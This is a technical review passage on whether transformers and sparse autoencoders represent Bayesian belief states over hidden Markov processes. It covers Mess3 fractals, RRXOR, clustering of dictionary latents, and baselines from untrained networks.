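| AA | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
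| AB | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| AAB | 0.540 | 0.423 | 0.037 |

The sequences AB and AAB end in the same token, but the most likely state is B after AB and A after AAB. After two As, a single B is more likely to be a stray emission than a change of state. A latent that detected only the latest token would not distinguish the two sequences, so such pairs help tell a belief latent from a token latent.

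Each token maps the whole triangle of beliefs to a smaller triangle shifted towards that token's corner. Applying the three maps repeatedly, in every order, gives copies within copies, so the reachable beliefs form a fractal. These beliefs never reach the corners. However long a run of As lasts, the probability of state A levels off at about 0.989, because the state may have just changed.

### The triangle in the residual stream

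Shai and colleagues trained a transformer with four layers, one attention head per layer, 64-dimensional activations and a context window of ten tokens. They ran it on all possible inputs, computed the correct belief for each, and fitted a linear map plus a constant from the final layer's activations to the beliefs. The map defines a plane in activation space, and the activations projected onto that plane closely reproduce the fractal.

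They also ran three controls:

- They repeated the fit at several stages of training. The fractal emerged gradually, and the error fell as the network's predictions improved.
- They fitted the map on 20 per cent of the data and tested it on the other 80 per cent. The error was similar.
- They assigned the beliefs to the wrong inputs while keeping the fractal itself. The regression then sent every activation to the centre of the triangle.

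The last control counters the concern that a regression from 64 numbers could fit any target shape. The first control suggests that training produced at least part of the fit, though an untrained copy of the network would be a more exact baseline.

None of the controls can separate the belief from the next-token prediction. In Mess3 the probability that the next token is A depends on the belief in this way:

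$$\Pr(\text{next token is A}) = 0.11375 + 0.65875\, b_A$$

The same formula holds for B and C, so the next-token probabilities determine the belief. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can distinguish the two for this process. Likewise, a latent that tracks "the hidden state is A" also tracks "the next token will be A".

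The output layer works with logits, though, which are the logarithms of the probabilities up to a constant. A plot of the ideal logits would be a triangle with bulging sides. The midpoint of each side would lie 71 per cent as far from the centre as a corner does, compared with 50 per cent in a straight-sided triangle. So the output doesn't strictly require straight sides, but a regression from the logits alone might still fit quite well. Running that regression would show how much of the result the output already explains.

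### RRXOR: beliefs that the last layer can drop

A second process, which Shai and colleagues call RRXOR, tests whether transformers keep more than the next-token prediction. It has five hidden states and emits two random bits followed by their exclusive-or. An observer who knows where each three-bit block begins will give even odds on the next bit in three situations: at the start of the block, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. But these situations lead to different predictions about later bits.

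A linear map recovers these beliefs poorly from any one layer and well from all the layers joined together. Shai and colleagues then measured how far apart the transformer's representations were for every pair of belief states. Distances between the true beliefs explained most of the variation in these measurements ($R^2 = 0.95$), and distances between next-token probabilities explained much less ($R^2 = 0.31$). This is better evidence than the Mess3 fractal that the transformer represents beliefs, because here beliefs and next-token probabilities predict different distances.

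The joined vector has an advantage, since a regression with more inputs can always fit at least as well. Shai and colleagues describe the shuffling and the held-out test only for Mess3, but both would have been more useful here.

They explain the poor fit at the last layer by arguing that distinctions with no effect on the next token can disappear before the output. Later positions can still get the information from earlier layers through attention. This suggests that the final layer is a reasonable place to use a dictionary to look for Mess3 beliefs, but a bad place to look for RRXOR beliefs. A crosscoder, which reads several layers at once, would suit RRXOR better.

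RRXOR is also easier in one way, because it has only 36 belief states and a dictionary could give each its own latent. Mess3's belief states form a fractal, so a dictionary with any finite number of latents would leave finer levels unresolved.

### What later work changed

A Bayesian update is recursive, with each new belief depending on the last, but attention processes all positions in parallel. Piotrowski and colleagues studied how a one-layer transformer handles this mismatch. They found that attention first computes an approximation, which they call the constrained belief. This belief starts from the long-run average and adds a separate correction for each token, as if that token were the only evidence. Each correction is multiplied by $1 - 3x$ for every step into the past, because the hidden state may have changed since.

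With $x = 0.05$ the factor is 0.85. A single A justifies a correction of (0.517, −0.258, −0.258), and a single B justifies the same numbers with the first two swapped. After AB, the sum is

$$\left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) + 0.85\,(0.517, -0.258, -0.258) + (-0.258, 0.517, -0.258) \approx (0.514, 0.630, -0.145).$$

A probability of −0.145 is impossible, so this point lies outside the triangle. Adding the corrections ignores how the pieces of evidence interact. The MLP then bends the result into the correct belief. (The matrices in the paper's appendix make every correction smaller by the same factor, which leaves the shape unchanged.)

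Piotrowski and colleagues saw both stages in trained networks. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that differed from the belief geometry, and after the MLP they matched it. The attention weights decayed as predicted and hardly depended on the tokens. When $x$ is above 1/3, the factor is negative, so the corrections have to alternate in sign. Attention weights can't be negative, and a network with one head did worse on these processes until it was given a second. The formula matched the intermediate fractal closely for $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.6 but deviated increasingly outside that range, so the example above, with $\alpha = 0.85$, is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for predicting a real network's activations.

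This affects where to place a dictionary. Between attention and the MLP, the position in the plane depends on how often each token has occurred, with recent tokens counting more. A latent pointing to corner A there would measure a weighted count of As relative to the other tokens, which would correlate with the probability of state A but not equal it.

This also makes the missing baseline more important. The constrained belief is a weighted sum over tokens, so a regression could probably build it from an untrained network too. The evidence that training produced a belief is therefore the difference between the two fractals, which takes a nonlinear step to compute.

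In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) studied how close the match gets with more training, using the same process and almost the same set-up. Over 10 million steps, ten times as many as Shai and colleagues used, the probe's error and the excess prediction loss both fell roughly as a power law in 16 separate runs. In one run that continued to 100 million steps, the probe's error eventually began to rise, then seemed to level off.

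Farrugia-Roberts suggests that a finite transformer can't compute the exact belief, so during training its activations pass close to that belief before converging to something slightly different. He came up with this explanation after seeing the error rise and used it to predict the plateau before it appeared, although its simplest version doesn't fit the error curve quantitatively. Longer training therefore doesn't guarantee a better target for a dictionary tested on Mess3. The probe's error at the chosen checkpoint shows how close any latent could get to the true belief.

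Other follow-ups extended the finding beyond single processes and small networks. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran three Mess3 processes and two others in parallel and merged their outputs into one token per step. A joint belief over all five would vary in 242 dimensions, but the activations occupied only about ten, two for each process, in orthogonal subspaces. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) reports a similar separation for interacting agents.

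Balcells and colleagues gave each of six open language models 20,000 letters from a hidden Markov model and probed the activations over the last quarter of the sequence. None of the language models had been trained on such processes. Across 40 processes, the best layer's $R^2$ ranged from 0.83 to 0.99. They chose processes that the models predicted well, so the range doesn't describe hidden Markov models in general. When they replaced the belief part of the activations with the correct belief, the models predicted about as well as before. Substituting an unrelated belief made predictions much worse. Shai and colleagues did not run this kind of causal test in 2024.

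### What an ideal dictionary would do

Searches found no published sparse autoencoder for a transformer trained only on Mess3, and a less thorough search found none for RRXOR. The nearest cases are a dictionary that Levinson trained on a network tracking several processes at once, and the sparse autoencoder in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, which did not improve the recovery of transitions between states. The analysis below is therefore a calculation from the Mess3 matrices, and no experiment has confirmed it.

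Suppose the activations contain the belief triangle and nothing else. The average belief over a long sequence is the centre, (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and the decoder's bias can supply it. Now give the dictionary one latent for each corner, with a decoder direction that points from the centre to that corner:

$$d_A = \left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13\right), \quad d_B = \left(-\tfrac13, \tfrac23, -\tfrac13\right), \quad d_C = \left(-\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, \tfrac23\right)$$

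These three directions add up to zero, so adding the same amount of all three changes nothing. If $m$ is the smallest of the three probabilities, then

$$b - \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13\right) = \sum_i b_i\, d_i = \sum_i (b_i - m)\, d_i.$$

Both sums reconstruct the belief exactly. In the first, the activations are the probabilities, and all three latents are active. In the second, each activation is a probability minus the smallest one, so at least one latent is always zero. The second scores better under an objective that rewards sparsity. Neither sum requires the triangle to have equal sides, so the same codes work if the network stores a stretched triangle.

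The sparser code distorts the probabilities. For the beliefs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), state A has the same probability, but its latent has the value 0.5 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. A correlation would hardly reveal this. If the beliefs covered the triangle evenly, the latent for A would still correlate with the probability of A at 0.95. Fitting all three latents together would recover the probabilities exactly, since

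$$b_A = \tfrac13 + z_A - \tfrac13 (z_A + z_B + z_C).$$

An autoencoder with only three ReLU or TopK latents can't compute this code exactly, because its encoder computes each latent with a single linear formula wherever that latent is active. The value $b_A - m$ needs two formulas, $b_A - b_B$ when B is the least likely state and $b_A - b_C$ when C is.

With four latents, a standard encoder can reconstruct every belief exactly by using a positive and a negative latent on each of two perpendicular axes through the centre. Two active latents are enough because the beliefs lie in a plane. The reconstruction is exact whichever way the axes point, so their directions are uninformative. The same solution was available to the Dyck-2 dictionaries.

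### One active latent, and why the triangle breaks into tiles

When only one latent can be active, the dictionary can no longer reconstruct most beliefs exactly, and the direction of each latent starts to matter. The best reconstruction uses the latent whose direction is closest to the belief and scales it. The table shows the codes for the four beliefs above and how much of the squared distance from the centre a single latent leaves unexplained. The six directions point from the centre to the three corners and the midpoints of the three sides.

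| Tokens | Sparse corner code (A, B, C) | Unexplained, three directions | Unexplained, six directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.775, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| AA | 0.962, 0, 0 | 0% | 0% |
| AB | 0.303, 0.540, 0 | 31% | 19% |
| AAB | 0.502, 0.386, 0 | 54% | 5% |

Corner latents represent a confident belief well but a divided one badly. For AAB, the best new latent points at the midpoint of the side between A and B. Someone reading its activations would probably label it "A or B, not C", which would be accurate even though the process has no such state.

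There is no natural number of latents at which to stop. The worst case is a belief whose angle is halfway between those of two neighbouring latents. Three evenly spaced directions leave 75 per cent of it unexplained, six leave 25 per cent, twelve about 7 per cent, and twenty-four about 2 per cent. A larger dictionary therefore reduces the error by cutting the triangle into thinner wedges that meet at the centre, with each latent active in one wedge. TopK with $k = 1$ can implement this tiling exactly.

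An L1 penalty favours the same result. With unit-length decoder directions, reconstructing a belief midway between two corner directions takes activations that add up to twice the belief's distance from the centre. A latent that points straight at the belief needs an activation of only half that total.

The published experiment closest to this calculation uses a circle instead of a triangle. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), dictionaries with 4, 8 and 24 latents covered the circle with more sparsely active latents as they grew, which reduced the loss slightly. According to the paper, using more latents on the circle may leave fewer for rarer features. In a Mess3 transformer, the triangle would compete for latents with whatever else the 64 numbers encode, such as position in the string. The calculation leaves out this competition, which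 would affect how finely a real dictionary divides the triangle.

### What counts as recovery

A claim that a dictionary has "found the belief state" could mean any of four things.

The weakest is that a group of latents spans the plane. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls this capture and distinguishes it from tiling. In its synthetic tests, a compact group of latents spanned each shape only at intermediate values of $k$. At low values the shape split across unrelated groups, and at high values many redundant latents were active at once. For Mess3, capture would be weak evidence for the dictionary, because Piotrowski and colleagues could already see the fractal with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance and uses no labels. The four axis latents would also pass this test.

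Finding the corners would be a better result, because neither reconstruction nor principal component analysis identifies them. One could project the decoder directions onto the plane and check whether three of them point to the corners more closely than they would after a random rotation. If they do, the dictionary has identified the hidden states but does not yet give the probability of each.

To represent the probability of A, a single latent has to track $b_A$ regardless of how the remaining probability is split between B and C. A high correlation isn't enough, as the figure of 0.95 shows. A stricter test compares contexts that have the same $b_A$ but different splits between B and C. A latent for the probability should have the same value in all of them, whereas one from the sparse corner code would be most active when the remaining probability is all on B or all on C. An autoencoder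 with three active latents could pass this test, since the first sum above needs only a linear encoder, but nothing in its training would favour that solution over rotated axes.

If each latent covers a region, the dictionary has fragmented the belief. Someone who knew which latents belonged together could still read the position from the group. But in a model with no known generator, a person would see a dozen latents with plausible separate labels and no sign that they describe one variable.

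By the definition used for brackets and parts of speech, only the third outcome recovers the belief, and the pressure for sparsity works against that outcome. Simplex, a research organisation that includes several of the belief-geometry researchers, attributes the mismatch to the sparse autoencoder's assumption that a network holds many orthogonal features, few of which are active at once. Beliefs about a single process are points in one triangle, and most of them are far from orthogonal. A 2025 progress report suggests that a better account of what networks represent could lead to a redesigned autoencoder.

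Mess3 also allows a causal test with a known answer. Moving the activation to corner A should make the next-token probabilities 0.7725 for A and 0.11375 for each of the other two tokens. The probability for A is below 0.85 because the state can change before the next token appears. If one corner latent at full strength produced these probabilities, that would be good evidence that its direction carries the belief to the output. It would not show that the network uses the belief for anything beyond the next token, because beliefs and next-token probabilities are linked in Mess3. Showing that would require using RRXOR, intervening at an early layer and measuring the effect two tokens later.

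## Five hidden processes at once: clusters of latents recover what single latents do not

When a dictionary tiles a belief triangle, researchers still have to work out which latents belong to the same triangle. Levinson built a pipeline to search for such groups in large language models and first tested it on a small transformer trained on the output of five hidden processes running side by side.

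### Five outputs in one token

Three of the processes are Mess3, with $(x, \alpha)$ set to (0.05, 0.85), (0.075, 0.90) and (0.10, 0.95). The other two are Bloch walks. A Bloch walk emits one of four symbols at each step, and no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate it, although a device with a single quantum bit of memory can. An observer's belief about it is still a point $(b_1, b_2)$ in a plane, but the possible points lie in a disk instead of a triangle. Simplex treats such processes as a generalisation in which beliefs can fill convex shapes other than a simplex. From the matrices that Shai and colleagues give in their 2026 paper on factored representations, the four symbols have the probabilities

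$$\tfrac14(1 + u\,b_1), \quad \tfrac14(1 - u\,b_1), \quad \tfrac14(1 + u\,b_2), \quad \tfrac14(1 - u\,b_2),$$

where $u$ is about 0.79 for one of Levinson's walks and 0.97 for the other. At the centre of the disk all four symbols are equally likely.

At each step, the generator combines the five outputs into one token from a vocabulary of 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 432. The token's number does not show that it has five parts. The transformer has three layers, four attention heads per layer, 128-dimensional activations and a context of 16 tokens. It predicts the next token correctly 7.1 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent for random guessing.

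Judging by the matrices, this accuracy is close to the ceiling, though Levinson takes it as a sign of meaningful learning that is still far from saturation. An ideal predictor would be right only about 7.5 per cent of the time. The processes repeat their last symbol with probabilities of 0.67, 0.71, 0.73, 0.41 and 0.49, so a program that always predicted the previous token again would be right 6.9 per cent of the time. The transformer's accuracy therefore hardly shows that it uses anything before the last token. Its loss, compared with the lowest possible loss, would be more informative.

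These calculations define Mess3 as before, with $\alpha$ as an emission probability. In the appendix, Levinson instead describes 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 as the probabilities of staying in the same state. This is probably a slip, because (0.05, 0.85) is also the standard setting that Farrugia-Roberts used. The slip wouldn't affect the recovery scores if the code used the same matrices to generate the strings and to compute the beliefs.

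### A pipeline for grouping latents

Latents that tile one triangle cover different parts of it, but their decoder directions should all lie in the same plane. Levinson therefore groups latents by direction and then examines the shape that each group traces out:

1. Train TopK dictionaries with 256 latents on each layer's activations, using thirteen values of $k$ from 3 to 25.
2. Rescale the decoder directions to unit length and sort them into groups, each close to a low-dimensional subspace. The algorithm starts from directions that differ as much as possible, assigns each latent to the nearest subspace, refits the subspaces and repeats.
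3. Take one group at a time, set all other latents to zero, and add up what the group contributes to the reconstruction at each position.
4. Fit AANet to these contributions. AANet is a small autoencoder that describes every point as a mixture of a few extreme points. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so they give a position inside a simplex whose corners are the extreme points.
5. Fit it with two, three, four and five corners, and choose the number after which the error stops falling sharply (the "elbow").
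6. Use linear regression to find out which process's belief each group predicts best.

The best setting had $k = 12$, six groups and activations from layer 1. Each process got its own cluster, and Levinson labels the sixth cluster as noise. The table compares the clusters' scores on held-out data with a simple baseline. The baseline, calculated from the matrices, is how much of the belief's variance the process's own latest symbol would explain.

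| Process | R² from its cluster | R² from its latest symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Mess3 (0.05, 0.85) | 0.893 | about 0.80 |
| Mess3 (0.075, 0.90) | 0.719 | about 0.92 |
| Mess3 (0.10, 0.95) | 0.314 | about 0.98 |
| Bloch walk, *u* = 0.79 | 0.551 | about 0.65 |
| Bloch walk, *u* = 0.97 | 0.577 | about 0.95 |

The clusters average 0.61, which Levinson calls genuine but partial recovery. This is less impressive next to the baseline, which uses only the average belief after each symbol and already explains most of the variance. The table assumes that Levinson lists the clusters in the same order as the parameters, but in any order at most one cluster beats this baseline.

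Therefore, only the score of 0.893 suggests that a cluster contains more of the belief than the current symbol reveals. If the order is right, that cluster explains roughly half of what the symbol doesn't. The cluster that scored 0.314 doesn't even identify the current symbol reliably.

### What one latent could do at most

Levinson doesn't report how well single latents predict the beliefs in this network, but the symmetry of the processes limits how well they can. Over a long sequence, each belief varies equally in every direction of its plane. A linear regression on one latent can only predict points along a line, so it can explain at most half of the variance (an R² of 0.5).

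Four of the five clusters exceed that limit, two of them by a wide margin. These four contain information that no single latent could provide, though two latents would be enough to pass 0.5. This supports Levinson's idea of looking at groups of latents.

In the best cluster, latent 4 is active near the top corner of the triangle and latent 26 near the two bottom corners. Someone who saw only latent 26 couldn't tell which of the two bottom states was likely, or how likely it was. The dictionary has split the belief across latents, but a regression on the whole cluster can locate it much more accurately.

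However, Levinson describes the same pattern for these two latents on all three triangles. On the disks, latent 4 is active at the centre and latent 26 around the rim. The processes run independently and none is biased towards a corner, so a latent that followed only one process would be active equally often near each corner of the other two triangles. Both latents must therefore depend on several processes. They split the belief about one process and also mix it with beliefs about the others.

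A regression on latents that mix several processes can still predict one process well, because the contributions from the others can cancel. But such a cluster may also predict the other processes. Levinson reports each cluster's score only for its best-matching process. The scores for all thirty pairs of cluster and process would show how well the clusters separate the processes.

The size of the clusters also matters. With 256 latents in six groups, the average group has about 43. Levinson does not make clear whether the regression uses the activations of these latents or the few coordinates from AANet. If it uses the activations, 43 latents picked at random might also score well. Levinson used random groups as a control on the large language model Gemma-2-9B, but reports no such control here.

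### Choices that used the known beliefs

Levinson writes that the pipeline recovers all five processes without supervision. Training the dictionary, grouping the latents and fitting the simplexes are unsupervised, but Levinson seems to have chosen the setting shown in the table by how well its clusters predicted the true beliefs. It was the best of many settings. Thirteen values of $k$ and three layers give 39 combinations, and the number of groups appears to have varied too. Testing on held-out data guards against overfitting in the regression, but not in the choice of setting.

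Six groups also suits five processes plus some leftovers, but someone studying a language model wouldn't know how many groups to ask for. The median score over all settings would show how much the result depends on such choices, as would the score for a setting chosen without using the beliefs, for example by reconstruction error.

The best $k$ is also uncertain. The table lists 12, but elsewhere in the appendix Levinson writes that the dictionary with the best recovery of "the Mess3 component" has $k = 3$. Both could be true if $k = 3$ worked best for one of the Mess3 processes and $k = 12$ for all five processes together. The difference matters because a dictionary with three active latents can't have a separate active latent for each of the five processes.

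The elbow is at three for all the Mess3 clusters, as expected for a triangle. This might only show that the data are two-dimensional, because AANet uses $K - 1$ internal dimensions for $K$ corners, and its encoder and decoder can bend shapes. The Bloch walks would test this, since a disk is two-dimensional but has no corners. If the disks also have an elbow at three, this step can't distinguish a disk from a triangle. Levinson states in the main text that the elbow gives the right dimension for every process, but the appendix gives the result only for Mess3.

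### What factored beliefs predict for a dictionary

Shai and colleagues used the same kind of generator in their study of factored representations. They didn't train a dictionary, but their theory predicts what one should find. Each token reveals one symbol from every process, and an ideal observer can update each belief using only that process's symbol. If the beliefs start out independent, they stay independent, so the probability of any combination of states is the product of the separate probabilities:

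$$\eta = \eta_1 \otimes \eta_2 \otimes \eta_3 \otimes \eta_4 \otimes \eta_5$$

This is why the network loses nothing by storing five separate points in five planes, or ten dimensions in all.

To find each plane, they varied the symbols of one process while keeping the other four sequences fixed. They subtracted the average activation for each fixed combination and ran principal component analysis on the remainder. After training, capturing 95 per cent of the variance took 14 dimensions in total when the five processes were counted separately and 12 when they were counted together. The two counts would be equal if the subspaces shared no directions. Before training, the separate count was far larger than the joint count. The network also separated the five symbols in its token embeddings, before any attention.

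If Levinson's transformer stores its beliefs in the same way, it makes sense to group decoder directions by subspace, because latents that each follow one process would fall into five perpendicular planes. But a dictionary might not contain such latents. A Mess3 belief is almost never exactly at the centre of its triangle, so all five planes contribute at nearly every token, and sparsity doesn't help tell them apart. Shai and colleagues suggest that beliefs of this kind may explain why some latents in language models are active on a large share of tokens.

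Suppose the activations contain only the five beliefs. An exact reconstruction then needs two active latents per plane, or ten in all, so the effect of TopK depends on which side of ten $k$ lies:

- With $k = 12$, the trivial solution that was open to the bracket dictionaries is available again, now with ten axes. Nothing in the training objective makes these axes respect the five planes.
- With $k = 3$, at least two processes have no latent of their own at any given token. A latent for a combination, such as "near the top corner in all three triangles", can then reduce the error more than a latent for one process.

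Either case could produce mixed latents like 4 and 26, even if the network keeps its beliefs perfectly separate. A value such as $k = 5$ would at least let the dictionary use one latent per process at each token.

*The geometry of nonergodic composition* considers data that come from one of many sources at a time, such as text that is either a forum post or computer code. It predicts that each source's belief geometry grows or shrinks with the evidence for that source, so that eventually only a few geometries are active. Sparse dictionaries should work better on such data than on five processes that are always active.

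### Does the network mix the processes?

Levinson suggests instead that the scores are modest because the network encodes several processes along the same directions. When layer 1 is plotted on its principal components, the plot that best shows each process also separates the symbols of at least one other. For example, components 3 and 4 separate the symbols of both Bloch walks and of one Mess3 process.

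The plots can't settle whether this contradicts the perpendicular subspaces that Shai and colleagues found, as it seems to, because principal component analysis doesn't use information about which process is which. Suppose a network stores one process along the direction $e_1$ and another along the perpendicular direction $e_2$, with equal variance. The analysis may then return $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$, each of which mixes the two processes even though the network stores them separately.

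The component numbers fit this explanation. Levinson plots one Mess3 process on components 8, 9 and 11 and another on components 9, 10 and 11. Together these are four components, as many as two separate planes need. All five processes appear within the first eleven components, and Shai and colleagues also needed eleven dimensions to explain 95 per cent of the variance in their network. The plots are consistent with Levinson's network separating the processes, but they don't prove that it does.

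The two networks may still differ. Shai and colleagues examined the last of four layers and gave all three Mess3 processes the same parameters, whereas Levinson's best results come from layer 1. Their measure of overlap would allow a direct comparison. It takes the principal angles $\theta_i$ between two subspaces and averages the squares of their cosines:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \cos^2\theta_i$$

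Here $d$ is the dimension of the smaller subspace. The result is 0 for perpendicular subspaces and 1 if one contains the other. The overlap fell sharply as the network trained, but only for the first two components of each process, which are the ones needed to represent the belief.

### Where the missing information went

Levinson doesn't report a linear probe of the full activation vector, so there is no measured upper limit to compare the clusters' scores with. Regressing each process on the full activations, on all 256 latents, and on its cluster alone would show where information is lost. The first regression would measure what the network makes linearly available, the second how much of that the dictionary keeps, and the third how much the grouping keeps. For the process with a score of 0.314, the noise cluster would also be worth including, since it may contain some of that process's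 latents.

A linear probe could probably recover the beliefs accurately from the activations of Levinson's network. In *Beliefs in feedback*, a linear probe of the final layer recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992 in a transformer that tracked two interacting processes, one of them a Mess3 variant. If a probe of Levinson's network comes close to that, most of the accuracy is lost in the dictionary or in the grouping of latents.

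The same paper describes an intervention that would test the clusters causally. The researchers replaced the part of the activations that carried one process's belief with the corresponding part from another sequence. This closed about 98 per cent of the gap between the original prediction and the one Bayes' rule requires, although some other processes were harder to steer. One could swap a cluster's contribution to the reconstruction in the same way. If the cluster isolates one process, the predictions for that process should change and those for the other four should stay the same. With latents as mixed as 4 and 26, the predictions for the other processes would probably change too.

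Latents can also be grouped by when they are active instead of by direction. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a pipeline for language models that clusters latents by statistical dependencies in their activity. The five processes would be a natural test, because latents that follow different processes should be nearly independent, while two latents that tile the same triangle should rarely be active together. TopK complicates this a little, since only $k$ latents can be active at once across all five processes.

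In that work, the latents of real networks mostly covered overlapping regions of different sizes, which Goodfire calls dilution. Grouping latents can't separate processes that are mixed within a single latent, whichever statistic is used to group them. Goodfire has since proposed dictionaries that learn blocks of directions during training, and reports that on synthetic shapes these recovered the subspaces better than a standard sparse autoencoder. For Levinson's network, five blocks of two directions each would match the structure expected from factored beliefs.

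## A four-state process with an untrained network as control

Most of the clusters Levinson found predict the beliefs worse than the latest symbol alone would. X measured simple baselines of this kind directly, on transformers trained on a four-state hidden Markov process. The paper, posted in May 2026 and later revised, also includes a small test of a sparse autoencoder.

### One process, three degrees of visibility

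The process emits six visible tokens and moves between its states with these probabilities:

| Current state | Next: state 1 | Next: state 2 | Next: state 3 | Next: state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| State 2 | 10% | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| State 3 | 0% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| State 4 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

X keeps this transition matrix, $T$, fixed and changes only the emissions, giving easy, medium and hard versions in which the tokens reveal the state well, moderately or barely. In state 1, the most likely token has probability 0.78 in the easy version, 0.45 in the medium version and 0.24 in the hard version. In the hard version, the other states emit the same token with probabilities of 0.13 to 0.18, so seeing it is weak evidence for state 1.

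The transformers have two layers, four attention heads per layer and 64-dimensional activations. X trained 15 of them, one for each version and each of five random seeds, on 1,200 sequences of 40 tokens. Training stopped when the loss came within 0.02 nats per token of the ideal, the limit given earlier.

### Clusters in place of latents

The main method is K-means clustering, not a dictionary. K-means divides vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector lies close to the average of its group. The procedure is:

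1. Run the network on 800 new sequences. Use 480 of them for fitting and keep 160 for the final test.
2. Divide the activation vectors of the fitting sequences into four clusters.
3. Pair each cluster with one hidden state, using the pairing that agrees best with the true states.
4. Freeze the clusters and the pairing. On the test sequences, count how often each cluster follows each other cluster, and turn the counts into a transition matrix $\hat T$.
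5. Compare each row of $\hat T$ with the true row by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and average over the four rows.

The first row of $T$ is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0). Suppose the recovered row is (0.60, 0.22, 0.13, 0.05). The divergence is

$$0.70\ln\tfrac{0.70}{0.60} + 0.20\ln\tfrac{0.20}{0.22} + 0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.13} \approx 0.108 - 0.019 - 0.026 = 0.063,$$

where 0 would be a perfect match. A recovered row with 0.25 everywhere would score 0.58.

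The clusters correspond only roughly to the states. The network predicts each token before the current state's output is available, so even an ideal observer identifies the state correctly only 55.7 per cent of the time in the easy version, compared with 49.1 per cent for the clusters. X doesn't report how well the procedure would do on the exact beliefs, so it is unclear how low the divergence could go.

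### Trained and untrained networks

The table gives the average divergence over the five seeds. The shuffled control puts the recovered labels in a random order.

| Version | Trained | Untrained | Four-token history | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 1.032 | 0.379 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.964 | 0.355 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.779 | 0.367 |

In the easy version, an untrained copy of the network scores almost the same as the trained one, and the difference is no larger than one would expect from five seeds (*p* = 0.32). With only the shuffled labels for comparison, the trained network's result would have looked like a discovery. The two scores are probably so close because even a random network gives each token its own vector. The latest token nearly identifies the state that emitted it, so if clusters only group the activations by latest token, the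 transitions between them already look much like the transitions between states.

In the medium version, the trained network did better than the untrained one for every seed, by 0.049 on average. The untrained network's score of 0.271 is not far below 0.304, the best possible score for a matrix with four identical rows, which contains no information about transitions. In the hard version, neither network does noticeably better than a matrix with 0.25 in every cell, which would score 0.367.

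The history column comes from running K-means on the last four tokens instead of on activations. It scores worse than shuffled labels. Missing information can't explain this, because a matrix from uninformative clusters would score about 0.3 to 0.4. K-means treats any two different tokens as equally far apart, so its distances don't reflect which tokens come from the same state. The clusters presumably reflect which token was at which position, and their transition matrix puts high probability on the wrong transitions. A fairer control would use regression to predict the belief from the last four tokens, then cluster the predictions. Without that control, the medium result shows an advantage over random weights but not over a method that uses only recent tokens.

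### The belief probe

X also fitted a linear probe from the activations to the exact belief, as Shai and colleagues did for the Mess3 triangle. The first column below gives the probe's R² on held-out sequences, and the others give the KL divergence between the exact belief and the prediction.

| Version | Trained, R² | Trained, KL | Untrained, KL | Four tokens, KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.925 | 0.0291 | 0.0319 | 0.0272 |
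| Medium | 0.849 | 0.0246 | 0.0247 | 0.0114 |
| Hard | 0.777 | 0.00294 | 0.00293 | 0.0004 |

An R² of 0.925 would ordinarily pass for strong evidence that a network tracks beliefs. Yet the trained networks have no reliable advantage over the untrained ones, and a regression on the last four tokens does at least as well as either. (X reports no R² for the untrained networks, so the comparison rests on the divergences.)

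The four-token regression works best where the tokens are least informative. This fits the constrained belief that Piotrowski and colleagues described, which is a sum of one correction per token. When each token is weak evidence, the corrections hardly interact, so their sum is close to the exact belief. A linear regression on the tokens can compute such a sum without a network.

In the medium version, training improved the clusters but left the probe's error unchanged. A linear probe can recover a belief from directions in which the activations vary very little, whereas K-means clusters depend mostly on the directions with the largest variance. So training probably made the belief account for more of the variance in the activations without making it easier to recover linearly. Reconstruction error also depends mostly on high-variance directions, so a dictionary might differ between the trained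 and untrained networks even where a probe does not.

### How little the networks had to learn

The stopping rule demands very different amounts of learning in the three versions. The printed matrices let us calculate how much an ideal predictor gains from context. In the easy version, knowing the previous token lowers the loss by about 0.11 nats compared with knowing only the overall token frequencies. In the medium version, it lowers the loss by about 0.04 nats, and knowing the whole context lowers it by at most 0.107. A network that stops 0.02 nats short of the ideal in the medium version has therefore missed between a fifth and a half of the possible gain from context.

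In the hard version, using the entire context lowers the best achievable loss by less than 0.006 nats. A predictor that gave all six tokens equal probability would have a loss at most 0.009 nats above the ideal, well within the limit. X's hard networks average 0.019 nats above the ideal, so they predict slightly worse than this uniform predictor. A probe on their activations still reaches an R² of 0.777.

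Training was also very short. With 1,200 sequences in batches of 256 and a cap of 30 passes through the data, no network received more than 150 updates, whereas Shai and colleagues trained theirs for about a million steps. X interprets the hard version as the point where discrete states no longer describe the network well. That may also be true of a well-trained network, but these results can't establish it because the networks had hardly begun to use the context. The short training may also explain why the belief probe failed to separate trained from untrained networks. Repeating the comparison after much longer training would show whether the trained networks gain an advantage.

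X repeated the transition analysis with a second matrix, in which the states tend to follow each other in a cycle. The divergence rose in the same order, from 0.158 to 0.324 and then 0.466, but these networks stopped at the same limit of 0.02 nats.

### Swaps and forced states

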